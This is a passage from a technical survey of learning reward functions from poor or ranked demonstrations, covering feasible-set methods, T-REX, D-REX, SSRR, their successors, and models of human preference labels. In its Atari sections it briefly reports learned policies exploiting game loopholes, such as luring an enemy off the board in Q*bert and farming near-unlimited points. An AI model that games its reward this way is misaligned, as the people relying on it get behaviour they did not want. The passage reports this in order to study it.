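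Their smallest example has one real choice, between actions A₁ and A₂. The optimal expert takes A₁, so r(A₁) ≥ r(A₂). The weaker expert takes A₂ and falls short by at most ξ, so A₁ can be better by no more than ξ, or r(A₁) − r(A₂) ≤ ξ. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ξ is 0.1, the second condition keeps only 19% of the reward combinations that the first allowed.

In general, if a weaker expert takes an action that the optimal expert avoids, that action can lower the return by at most ξᵢ divided by how often the weaker expert takes it, with later visits discounted. An extra expert adds nothing if it behaves exactly like the optimal one, or if its limit ξᵢ is as large as the greatest possible return, 1/(1 − γ). The most informative extra expert acts very differently from the optimal one but earns nearly the same return. A uniformly poor demonstrator usually acts very differently too,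 but its return is well below optimal.

Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller set is never easier than the problem with one expert, and that it can take many more samples when the weaker experts choose their actions with low probability.

### Removing the optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues keep the limits and drop the optimal expert. They describe each demonstrator k by an occupancy measure d_k, the share of discounted time spent on each combination of state and action, so that the return under a reward r is the dot product r · d_k. Each demonstrator also comes with a declared level ε_k, the most by which it falls short. Writing SubOpt(r, d) for the suboptimality gap of d under r, they define the feasible set as

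R(D) = { r : SubOpt(r, d_k) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k }.

This set is the intersection of one set per demonstrator. Rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1, because otherwise shrinking a reward towards zero would satisfy any limit. All the conditions are linear, so a standard solver can search the set when the numbers of states and actions are moderate.

Adding a demonstrator adds a condition, so the set can shrink or stay the same but never grow. It strictly shrinks exactly when some surviving reward makes the newcomer look worse than its declared level. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition that guarantees this:

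ε′ < α / |Z|,

where Z is the set of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time the newcomer spends outside it. If the earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the newcomer spends half its time elsewhere, its level has to be below 0.005. The number is so small partly because a reward that sums to 1 over many pairs is small at most of them.

A shrinking set is only useful if it shrinks towards the right rewards. Let d* be the occupancy of the truly optimal policy, which nobody has demonstrated. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error by the worst case,

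Gap = the largest value of SubOpt(r, d*) over all r in R(D).

If the gap is zero, the truly optimal policy is optimal under every surviving reward. They prove two bounds on the gap, both of which assume that the declared levels are true.

One bound depends on closeness to the optimum. For any weighted average d of the demonstrators' occupancies, with ε the same average of their levels,

Gap ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

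where the first term adds up the absolute differences between d and d*. This gives little help with uniformly poor demonstrators. If each of them really falls short by at least 0.3, every true level is at least 0.3, and so is every average of them.

The other bound needs no demonstrator to be close to optimal, and so matters more here. Call a reward r̃ bad if d* falls short by more than δ under it. For every bad reward, the theorem requires some demonstrator k, and some reward r′ under which d* is optimal, such that

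(r̃ − r′) · (d* − d_k) > 0 and ε_k − δ ≤ SubOpt(r′, d_k) ≤ ε_k.

The first condition means that changing the reward from r′ to r̃ widens the lead of the optimal policy over demonstrator k. By the second, k is already within δ of its limit under r′. If both hold for every bad reward, the gap is at most δ. The proof takes one line:

SubOpt(r̃, d_k) = SubOpt(r̃, d*) + (r̃ − r′) · (d* − d_k) + SubOpt(r′, d_k).

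The three terms on the right are more than δ, more than 0, and at least ε_k − δ, so their sum exceeds ε_k. The bad reward therefore violates k's limit and is excluded from the set. Kim and colleagues show that, under a slightly stronger version of the condition, a finite number of demonstrators is enough. But the condition refers to d*, so nobody can check it from the demonstrations alone.

### Portals and arithmetic tools

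Even when the set of remaining rewards is small, a rule is needed for choosing one. A constant reward satisfies every limit because it gives all policies the same score, so none falls short of the best. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the remaining reward that most separates the average demonstrator from a baseline policy, which they assume is much worse than the demonstrators.

The researchers tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that carry the agent to another square. In the harder of two cases, each demonstrator knew the right action at one portal and otherwise moved as though the portals didn't exist. They recorded 100 runs from each demonstrator and repeated the test on 20 random maps. The scores below are SubOpt(r̂, d*), the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward r̂, so lower is better.

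| Average score | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal, feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last, feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

In the last two rows, the twentieth demonstrator knows every portal and is optimal, so only the first two rows test learning from poor demonstrators alone. In those rows, the feasible-set method improved greatly as coverage grew, while maximum entropy hardly changed. The measure is a little generous, since a constant reward would score a perfect 0. The selection rule keeps the method from choosing a constant reward, but the score doesn't directly show how well a robot trained on the learned reward would perform.

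The second test used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each task was an arithmetic question that took one to five calls to tools such as "add" or "divide" to answer. Each of the five demonstrators knew one of the five tools and wrote "unknown" in place of any other tool's name. Kim and colleagues checked how often the trained model scored the correct sequence of calls above a copy with one wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, it did so in 70.2% of comparisons on average, rising from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five. With maximum entropy, it did so in 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

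However, the comparison's setup favours the new method. The baseline policy was the correct sequence with every tool name replaced by the same placeholder, "unknown". Every error a demonstrator made was identical to the baseline's, so subtracting the baseline from the demonstrations largely cancels the errors and leaves the correct calls. Few real demonstrators make errors that are so easy to reproduce.

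In both tests, no demonstrator could do the whole task well, but for each portal and each tool at least one of them did the right thing. The demonstrators were uniformly poor when judged by complete runs, yet their data contained all the pieces of a good run. The delivery robot's operator has no colleagues with complementary skills.

### Votes and vetoes

Kim and colleagues also criticize methods that fit a single reward to all the data by maximum likelihood. Their counterexample for maximum entropy has two actions, with one demonstrator who almost always takes the better action and many who always take the worse one. The likelihood combines the evidence from all the demonstrators, so enough bad ones outweigh the good one. A feasible set instead keeps only the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's limit. A tight limit on the good demonstrator therefore holds however many bad ones there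 are, but a single mistaken limit can also exclude rewards that all the correct limits allow.

Their counterexample for ranking-based estimators, which fit a reward to comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, is less convincing. It has three actions, a₁ to a₃, ordered from best to worst. One demonstrator always takes a₁, two middling ones almost always take a₂, and a bad one takes a₃. The estimator receives three comparisons, each ranking one of the other demonstrators above the bad one. Since two of the three favour a₂, the fitted reward puts all the reward on a₂ and none on a₁.

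The mathematics is right, but the example includes an optimal demonstrator and leaves out the most important comparison, between that demonstrator and a middling one. Adding one such comparison gives a₁ the highest reward again. The example shows that a ranking estimator can go wrong when the comparisons are badly chosen, but not that rankings fail when all the demonstrations are poor.

### Limits that flatter the demonstrators

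The weakest point of the feasible-set method is that someone has to supply the levels, and the guarantees hold only if those levels are correct. A demonstrator's shortfall is defined by the true reward, which nobody knows. A racing team may know that a driver is within three seconds of the best lap, but if it cared only about lap time, it would not need to infer a reward.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest treating unknown levels as settings to tune, starting loose and tightening them while watching performance on held-out data. Judging that performance again requires some measure of success. In their experiments, they set every level to 0.1, including the level for the demonstrator who knew all 20 portals.

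Suppose the designer of the delivery robot gets the levels exactly right and declares that A falls short by at most 3.4, B by at most 2.6 and C by at most 2.0. The table compares five rewards against these limits. Each reward is written as a weight for a delivery and a weight for a collision.

| Reward | A's shortfall | B's shortfall | C's shortfall | Within the limits? | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
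| (0.8, −0.6), the true reward | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | yes | Q |
| (1, 0), only deliveries count | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | no | P |
| (0, −1), only collisions count | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | no | Q |
| (−1, 0), deliveries are bad | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | yes | A |
| (−0.8, 0.6), the opposite reward | 0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | yes | A |

The limits exclude two rewards that are at least half right but keep (−1, 0), the exact opposite of the true reward. An upper limit on incompetence can only remove rewards that make the operator look too bad, and (−1, 0) makes the operator look excellent. The weights whose squares sum to 1 form a circle. The three limits remove about half of this circle but none of the part where A is the best outcome, so that part's share rises from 30% of the possible rewards to 62% of the remaining ones.

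Kim and colleagues' more promising theorem doesn't apply here. It requires Q's lead over at least one demonstrator to widen when the true reward is replaced by the bad one, (−1, 0). Q beats all three runs under the true reward but loses to all three under (−1, 0), so its lead over every demonstrator shrinks. These runs share the same failing, whereas the portal demonstrators each lacked something different.

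The rule for choosing within the set makes things worse. Kim and colleagues suggest a uniformly random policy as the baseline when no natural one is available. If that means picking at random from the five outcomes, the reward that best separates the operator from the baseline is about (−0.96, 0.27), which again makes A the best. The rule assumes that the demonstrators beat the baseline, but this operator doesn't. An optional penalty in the same paper would also discourage rewards that make undemonstrated behaviour such as P and Q attractive, although both are better than anything the operator did.

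Small errors in the levels can also be serious. If the designer declares 1.7 for C instead of 2.0, every reward that gives deliveries a positive weight is ruled out, including the true one. The remaining rewards all penalize deliveries, but the designer gets no warning because the set isn't empty.

Lower limits would exclude the rewards that the upper limits miss. If the designer declares that A falls short by any amount, that rules out every reward under which A is best. If the designer could declare all three shortfalls exactly, only the true reward would remain. But few people could quantify how far a run fell short of a best run they have never seen, and comparing two runs they have seen is much easier.

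## Learning a reward from a ranking of poor demonstrations

Suppose the operator ranks run C above B, and B above A. A learner that receives this ranking no longer has to assume that any of the runs was good. It searches for a reward function under which C has a higher return than B, and B a higher return than A, even if all three are far from optimal.

Brown, Goo and colleagues describe their aim as finding a reward that explains the ranking of the demonstrations, rather than one that justifies the demonstrations themselves. Their algorithm, Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), identifies what becomes more or less common as the demonstrations improve. If the same trend continues beyond the best demonstration, a policy that extrapolates from it can outperform them all. The all-zero reward makes any behaviour optimal, but it can't explain a strict ranking because it gives every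 demonstration the same return.

### How T-REX works

T-REX starts with a list of recordings ordered from worst to best. It needs only what the recordings show, such as video frames, not the demonstrator's actions.

1. Pick two recordings at random and cut a snippet of equal length from each. The snippets last 50 steps in the robot tasks and 50 to 100 observations in most of the video games.
2. Label the snippet from the higher-ranked recording as the better one.
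3. Feed each observation to a neural network that outputs a reward r̂(s), and add up the outputs over each snippet to get its predicted return.
4. Adjust the network so that the labels become more probable under the Bradley–Terry model.
5. Once the network is trained, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores highly on r̂.

For a pair in which snippet j comes from the better recording and snippet i from the worse one, the quantity to minimize in step 4 is

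loss = −log( exp(r̂(j)) / [exp(r̂(i)) + exp(r̂(j))] ),

where r̂(i) and r̂(j) are the predicted returns. If j's predicted return is higher by 2, the loss is 0.13. If it is lower by 2, the loss is 2.13. Steps 1 to 4 are an ordinary classification problem.

Cutting a dozen recordings into snippets yields thousands of training pairs, but some are mislabelled because a good run can contain bad stretches. In most of the games, Brown, Goo and colleagues also require the snippet from the better run to start no earlier than the snippet from the worse run. This prevents T-REX from comparing the opening of a good run with the end of a bad one. It also favours rewards that rise as the game goes on, an assumption about the task that comes from the designers rather than the ranking.

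### What the ranking settles for the delivery robot

Under a linear reward, each comparison restricts the weights to a *half-space*, the region on one side of a line through the origin. B has one more delivery than A and the same number of collisions, so ranking B above A means that w₁ > 0. C has one fewer collision than B and the same number of deliveries, so ranking C above B means that w₂ < 0. Together, these two comparisons rule out three quarters of the circle of possible directions. The excluded directions include every reward that makes A the best outcome, such as (−1, 0), which the declared shortfalls could not exclude.

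We describe each remaining direction by its angle below the delivery axis. The reward (1, 0), which counts only deliveries, is at 0 degrees, and (0, −1), which counts only collisions, is at 90 degrees. P has two more deliveries and four more collisions than Q, so the two tie when 2w₁ + 4w₂ = 0, at 26.6 degrees. P is better at smaller angles and Q at larger ones. The true reward is at 36.9 degrees, but the ranking is consistent with every angle from 0 to 90 degrees.

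The next table adds the shortfalls the designer declared earlier, which were at most 3.4 for A, 2.6 for B and 2.0 for C. The last three columns give the share of the remaining directions under which each outcome is best.

| What the learner knows | Directions left | A best | P best | Q best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 360° | 30% | 36% | 33% |
| Declared shortfalls | 178° | 62% | 10% | 28% |
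| Ranking | 90° | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Ranking and declared shortfalls | 14° | 0% | 28% | 72% |

Together, the two kinds of information limit the direction to between 22.6 and 36.9 degrees. This range is less than a sixth as wide as the one the ranking alone leaves, but it still contains the angle where P and Q swap places, and P's share of it has hardly changed.

The ranking can't separate P from Q because the better run in every pair is at least as good on both features, so the operator never has to trade deliveries against collisions. One more poor run, even one worse than C, could settle the matter. For example, the operator might record a run with three deliveries and four collisions, for a true return of 0. C has one fewer delivery and two fewer collisions, so ranking C above the new run means that w₁ + 2w₂ < 0, which excludes every direction under which P beats Q.

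Without that run, T-REX with a linear reward would still choose Q. The predicted returns differ by w₁ between A and B, by −w₂ between B and C, and by w₁ − w₂ between A and C. The loss is symmetric in w₁ and −w₂, so the fit makes them equal and the learned direction is 45 degrees. Q is the right choice for this user. T-REX would also choose Q for a user whose reward lies at 20 degrees, because that user would rank A, B and C in the same order. But that user would prefer P, whose return would be about 3.3, against 2.8 for Q.

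The ranking does guarantee an improvement on the demonstrations. Q has more deliveries and fewer collisions than any of the three runs, so it beats them all under every reward that the ranking allows. P isn't guaranteed to beat them. Its return under the true reward is 1.6, compared with 0.4 for C, but for a user at more than 56.3 degrees its extra collisions would make it worse than C. Beating the demonstrator is therefore easier than finding the best policy, and most of the evidence for ranking methods is about beating the demonstrator.

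### What T-REX achieved in 2019

Brown, Goo and colleagues first tested T-REX on three simulated robots: the running HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. Each had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. The demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning agent early in its training, and the researchers ranked them by true return. The numbers below are distances travelled.

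| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 9 worst runs | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, 24 worst runs | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, 9 worst runs | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Ant, 12 worst runs | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant, 40 worst runs | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

T-REX did best on Hopper, where it learned from very poor runs to travel nearly the best achievable distance. HalfCheetah's worst runs show the robot crawling, and the policy T-REX learned from them beat the demonstrator by crawling faster, not by running. On Ant, T-REX did much worse than the best demonstration when it had 40 runs to learn from. The learned reward for Ant also tracked the true reward less closely than the learned rewards for the other robots did.

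The better-known results come from eight Atari video games. Each game had 12 demonstrations, and ranking them takes at most 66 comparisons. An earlier method by Ibarz and colleagues, which collects preferences while the policy is learning, used 3,400 labels. Brown, Goo and colleagues hid the on-screen score and number of lives from the reward network so that it couldn't rely on them.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
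|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four of them. In five games, the learned reward also predicted the scores of runs much better than those it was trained on, which is direct evidence that it extrapolated. The results in the other three games need more explanation.

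In Hero, a maze game with several objectives, T-REX scored no points. In Pong, its learned reward was higher for long games with no clear winner, and the resulting policy happened to outscore a demonstrator who lost every game. The learned reward for Q*bert predicted the true score poorly, yet the policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. The policy had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. A high score on the true reward therefore doesn't prove that the learned reward captured the game.

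The demonstrations were also easier to learn from than a clumsy person's would be. Most came from agents partway through training on the true reward, so their later runs differed from their earlier ones largely because the agents had improved on that reward. Brown, Goo and colleagues found that ranking the robots' runs in the order the agent produced them worked about as well as the true ranking in most cases. A person's poor runs may differ for reasons that have little to do with the goal.

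T-REX had mixed results when it learned from recordings of human beginners, even though the researchers again used true scores to rank them. It beat the best recording in Q*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It did worse than the best recording in Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600), which, like Hero, involve mazes and competing objectives.

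For every Atari result, the researchers trained three policies from different random starting points and reported the one with the highest true score. That shows what the method can achieve, but a user who doesn't know the true reward can't tell which of the three policies is best.

### Making the ranking with noise

Ranking takes a person's time, and runs of similar quality are hard to put in order. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) generates the ranking automatically. Its algorithm, Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), first uses behaviour cloning to fit a policy to unranked demonstrations, then runs that policy at several noise levels. At level ε, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise follows the policy. D-REX ranks every run with less noise above every run with more,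 and passes the ranking to T-REX.

The idea is that whatever disappears as the noise increases was probably something the demonstrator was trying to achieve. This requires the clone to be better than random behaviour, and an appendix to the paper analyses when added noise causes more mistakes. Suppose there are n actions in each state, only one of them is best, and the clone picks it with probability q. The share of mistaken actions at noise level ε is then

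(1 − ε)(1 − q) + ε(n − 1)/n.

This share goes from 1 − q without noise to 1 − 1/n with full noise, so noise adds mistakes only if q is greater than 1/n. The paper simplifies the formula by assuming that n is large, which makes the condition easy to miss. With four actions and a clone that picks the best one 20% of the time, full noise reduces the mistakes from 80% to 75%, so D-REX would rank the runs backwards.

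The delivery robot's operator violates the assumption if "random" means choosing among the five outcomes with equal probability. D-REX would then learn a reward that makes A the best outcome, as the feasible-set method did with the same random baseline. But a real robot steered at random would probably deliver nothing, and the operator would then easily satisfy the assumption.

D-REX can still learn systematic errors from demonstrations that are better than random. For example, the joystick that pulls to the left makes the operator clip the same door frame on every run. The clone copies this habit but clips the frame less often as more noise is added to its actions, so clipping the frame looks like something the operator wanted. A person ranking the runs could avoid this mistake by preferring those in which the robot missed the frame.

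Brown, Goo and Niekum tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, again using partly trained agents that were clearly better than random play as demonstrators. As a check, they also trained agents on the games with a reward of 1 for every step survived, which ignores the demonstrations.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | – |
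| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks and failed on Pong. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, an agent that only tried to stay alive also beat the best demonstration (last column), so these successes are weaker evidence that D-REX learned something about the game. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence, because an agent can survive in them indefinitely by doing nothing. The researchers report that in Q*bert, D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives nearly unlimited points.

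As with T-REX on Atari, each of these scores comes from the best of three training runs, as judged by true reward. Hopper's runs varied widely, with a mean of 2,072 and a standard deviation of 1,574. D-REX also needed some human knowledge. For the games, the researchers added recordings in which the agent does nothing and ranked them last, because some agents otherwise sat at the start screen collecting small rewards. Ranking inaction last is reasonable for a video game, but the researchers acknowledge that doing nothing may be the best choice in very risky situations.

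### A condition for beating the demonstrator

The D-REX paper also gives a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the learned policy. Suppose the learned reward is linear, its weights have absolute values that sum to at most 1, and it differs from the true reward by at most e in any state. The learned policy then has a higher true return than the demonstrations' average if

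J(π*) − J(demonstrations) > d + 2e / (1 − γ),

where d is the largest difference between π* and π̂ in any one feature count.

The proof bounds the policy loss of π̂, which has two parts. The first is the learned weights multiplied by the difference in feature counts, which is at most d because the weights' absolute values sum to at most 1. The second comes from errors in the reward. Each policy can accumulate at most e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ) of error, and the two policies' errors could have opposite signs, so this part is at most 2e/(1 − γ). If the demonstrator's shortfall is larger than d + 2e/(1 − γ), the learned policy must be better than the demonstrator.

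Since e is the largest error in any state, a large error in one state can violate the condition even if neither policy ever visits that state. With γ = 0.99, the factor 2/(1 − γ) is 200, so an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the right-hand side. A neural network trained only on poor runs has no training data for many of the states that better runs would reach.

Checking the condition also requires information the learner doesn't have. The demonstrator's shortfall depends on the true reward and d depends on how the best policy behaves, and inverse reinforcement learning is mainly useful when these are unknown.

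The condition can also fail when the learner beats its demonstrator. If the delivery robot chooses P, its true return is 1.6, while the operator averages −0.27. The left-hand side is 2.4 + 0.27 = 2.67, but P has four more collisions than Q, so d alone is 4.

The result holds however the learner obtained an accurate reward, so it isn't specific to rankings. Its condition is easiest to satisfy when the demonstrator is very poor, because the left-hand side is then large, but this mostly reflects how little is required to beat such a demonstrator. As Kim and colleagues point out, the theory guarantees improvement on the demonstrator, not recovery of the rewards that make the best policy optimal.

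### How much ambiguity a ranking removes

Two further results in the D-REX paper more directly support the use of rankings. In both, ambiguity is the volume of reward weights consistent with what the learner knows.

According to one proposition, a complete ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity about the reward than knowing which policy is best. This is because knowing the best policy means knowing that it beats each of the others, and a complete ranking includes all those comparisons plus the ones among the rest. The extra comparisons can matter when circumstances change. For example, if a robot has to choose among three doors and the best one is locked, it needs the full ranking to tell which of the other two is better.

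A ranking of poor demonstrations, however, doesn't include the best policy, so the proposition doesn't cover it. The delivery example also shows why volume can mislead. Knowing only that Q is the best outcome leaves a third of the circle, whereas ranking A, B and C leaves a quarter, so the ranking is more informative by volume. But every reward in the larger set leads the robot to Q, while 30% of those in the smaller set lead it to P.

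The other result is a corollary about how quickly comparisons reduce ambiguity. If each comparison is a random half-space that contains the true reward, the paper concludes that each one removes half of the remaining wrong rewards. Removing x per cent of them then takes

k = log₂( 1 / (1 − x/100) )

comparisons, which is about 7 for 99% and 10 for 99.9%. If this held in practice, a handful of labels would almost settle the user's goal.

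Brown, Goo and Niekum acknowledge that drawing random half-spaces from the true reward is infeasible in practice. Real comparisons come from whatever runs exist, and many are redundant. For the delivery robot, ranking C above A follows from the other two comparisons, so three comparisons leave a quarter of the circle instead of the predicted eighth. If the reward is linear and the comparisons are between whole runs, all 66 comparisons among 12 ranked demonstrations follow from the 11 between neighbours.

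Even truly random comparisons don't keep halving the ambiguity. The derivation assumes that every wrong reward is equally easy to eliminate, but rewards close to the true one agree with it on most comparisons. With two weights, a random comparison eliminates a reward at an angle of φ degrees from the true one with probability φ/180. Averaging over all angles, the share of the circle that survives k comparisons is

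1 / (k + 1).

The first comparison therefore removes half the circle. Seven comparisons leave an eighth of it on average, whereas halving each time would leave 1/128. With many features, most wrong rewards are nearly at right angles to the true one, so each of the first few comparisons removes about half of those remaining. The rewards closest to the true one still take the longest to eliminate, and they matter most when two good policies are close, as P and Q are.

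Rankings also require differences in quality. Kim and colleagues note that ranking methods don't apply when demonstrators are equally good overall but skilled at different things. Their portal demonstrators, who each knew the way through one portal, roughly fit this description. A ranking would treat them as tied and lose the information about which portal each understood.

### From the order of noise levels to their effects

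D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but not the distance between them. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay criticize this in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020). Suppose that a clone scores 100 without noise, 98 with 10% noise and 20 with 50% noise. D-REX ranks the three runs in that order but treats the two differences as equally informative. The loss keeps falling as the predicted gap in any correctly ordered pair grows, so the network gets no information about whether a gap is 2 points or 78. For its simulated robots, D-REX discards pairs whose noise levels are less than 0.3 apart, which removes the least reliable labels but doesn't restore the sizes of the gaps.

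Chen, Paleja and Gombolay's Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR) estimates how performance falls as noise increases. It first learns a rough reward with adversarial IRL, in which one network learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the learner's behaviour while the learner is trained to make its behaviour indistinguishable from them. A variant called Noisy-AIRL also uses the noisy runs at this stage. SSRR then scores the runs at each noise level with the rough reward and fits a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to the scores. Finally, it trains a new reward network so that each run's predicted return matches the curve's value at that run's noise level. This teaches the network how much worse a noisy run is, and fitting a smooth curve reduces the effect of individual lucky or unlucky runs.

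The repair introduces new assumptions. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) object that the adversarial step takes a lot of computation and tends to work poorly on complex problems with many inputs. They also warn that choosing the shape of the curve in advance may bias the results. A more basic concern for uniformly poor demonstrations is that the rough reward comes from a method that treats the demonstrator as competent, so a demonstrator who does worse than chance could produce a curve that slopes the wrong way. The SSRR researchers also selected learned rewards by how well they correlated with the true reward, which a real user could not do.

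Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, criticize the use of noise to make a policy worse. A random action may be harmless in one state and disastrous in another, so the same noise level can produce very different runs. Noise also produces only some kinds of poor performance. Adding it to a robot's movements, for example, doesn't show what happens when the robot steadily follows the wrong route. They tried more systematic ways of making a policy worse, and report learned rewards that matched the true one as well as or better than those from a leading earlier method.

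### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have applied T-REX in new settings without changing its central loss. *TROFI* (2025) uses it to label a fixed collection of recorded behaviour with rewards for offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner can't try new actions. Only some of the recordings need a ranking. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses T-REX to learn rewards for business software agents, because it can learn from non-expert trajectories when data are scarce and uneven in quality.

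Crowley and colleagues address long tasks and tasks with opponents, both of which had caused trouble for T-REX and D-REX. They test their method, SPLASH, on capture-the-flag between autonomous boats. A short snippet of a game may show one boat defending and another attacking, so it makes little sense to ask which of two snippets is better. SPLASH therefore compares complete games, using a sample of frames from each. It also drops the rule that the better snippet can't start earlier than the worse one, because that rule pushes the reward to rise over time, and a team can lose ground it has gained. It instead trains the reward to be higher at the end of a won game than at the start of any game, and lower at the end of a lost one.

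Human demonstrators choose high-level manoeuvres such as "attack" or "defend", and SPLASH adds noise to those choices. It discards any pair in which the supposedly better run has a lower score or a worse result. Crowley and colleagues report that SPLASH clearly outperforms earlier methods in simulation, and they have run the resulting policies on real boats. But the user must provide a score and a definition of success, and so must already solve part of the problem that the ranking was meant to solve. The delivery robot has no comparable score until someone decides how to weigh collisions against parcels delivered.

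Other work changes the labels people provide. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, ask people to rate each trajectory as, for example, "bad", "neutral" or "good". The method treats the ratings as an order without assuming equal steps between them. In tests on simulated robots, with both human and simulated ratings, it matched or outperformed existing methods based on ratings or preferences. Rating trajectories takes less effort than comparing every pair, but a coarse scale would probably put runs A, B and C together under "bad" and lose their order.

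*Robometer* (2026) applies comparisons to general reward models for robots that handle objects. Earlier such models learned from labels showing how far each moment of a successful recording had progressed towards the goal. These labels are hard to assign to a failed attempt, but a person can still compare it with another attempt. *Robometer* therefore uses both progress labels and comparisons for training, and creates some of the comparisons by playing videos backwards or pairing a recording with the wrong task. Adding comparisons made the model better at telling successful attempts from poor ones, even when all the original recordings came from experts.

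*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) tests T-REX against a newer method as the demonstrations get worse. The researchers sorted the demonstrations by true return and trained both methods on subsets such as the worst 60%. On a simple pole-balancing task, both methods still beat the best demonstration. T-REX did exceptionally well on HalfCheetah, but on the remaining tasks the new method generally held up better as quality fell. It also learned to play Lunar Lander from human recordings, while the baseline imitation methods apparently learned nothing useful from them.

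## What a preference label measures

Ranking methods treat the judgement "C went better than B" as a comparison of the two runs' returns, but the person making it may be judging something else. They may be rating the operator's skill and setting luck aside, judging from only part of each run, or favouring a driving style that another user would dislike. The same label supports a different reward function in each case.

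### Outcomes and decisions

When labellers compare short clips, the Bradley–Terry model usually counts only the reward collected within each clip, which is called the *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a clip starts and what it leads to. They replace partial return with *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip σ is

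regret(σ) = V*(start) − [partial return(σ) + V*(end)],

where V*(s) is the highest return obtainable from state s onwards. The probability of preferring σ₁ to σ₂ is then a logistic function of regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁).

The two models rank two clips of a fast car near a brick wall differently. In one, the car heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car starts on a collision course but escapes with a scrape. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a crash and 1 for a scrape, and the first car could have turned away without penalty.

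| Clip | V* at start | Partial return | V* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 0 − (0 − 100) = 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |

Under the partial-return model, 73% of labels favour the car that is about to crash, while almost all labels under the regret model favour the escape. When outcomes depend on chance, a fuller version of regret compares each action's expected return with the best expected return available, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

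The two models agree on complete runs that start in the same state and involve no chance, so the choice between them need not affect the ranking of A, B and C. The choice matters more for methods like that of Christiano and colleagues, whose raters saw only short clips.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels based on regret always identify the optimal policies. Only optimal clips have zero regret, so the clips at the top of the ordering show which actions are best. Labels based on partial return can fail to identify the optimal policies, because adding a constant to the reward for every step changes all clips of equal length by the same amount and leaves their labels the same. But the constant can change which policy is best. If a robot receives -1 per step until it reaches its goal, adding 2 makes each step worth +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever.

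The researchers also tested both models on people. Participants learned a game in which a delivery van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep, then compared pairs of clips. After filtering, 1,812 labels from 50 people remained. The average loss (lower is better) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. Regret fits better, but both models leave much unexplained. Part of the remaining loss comes from "same" answers, for which no model's loss can be below 0.69. Both models led to near-optimal policies when there were plenty of labels, and regret did so more often when there were few.

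However, the regret model assumes that labellers can recognize optimal behaviour. Someone who has never seen the robot driven well may not know what the best route looks like. Optimal behaviour in the van game was deliberately hard to work out, so the regret model's better fit there is some evidence that it still works when this assumption doesn't fully hold.

If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return, the reward it learns is actually an *advantage*, the amount by which each action falls short of the best one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of treating this advantage as a reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tries to bring people's labels closer to the model that the learner assumes.

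### What the labeller cannot see

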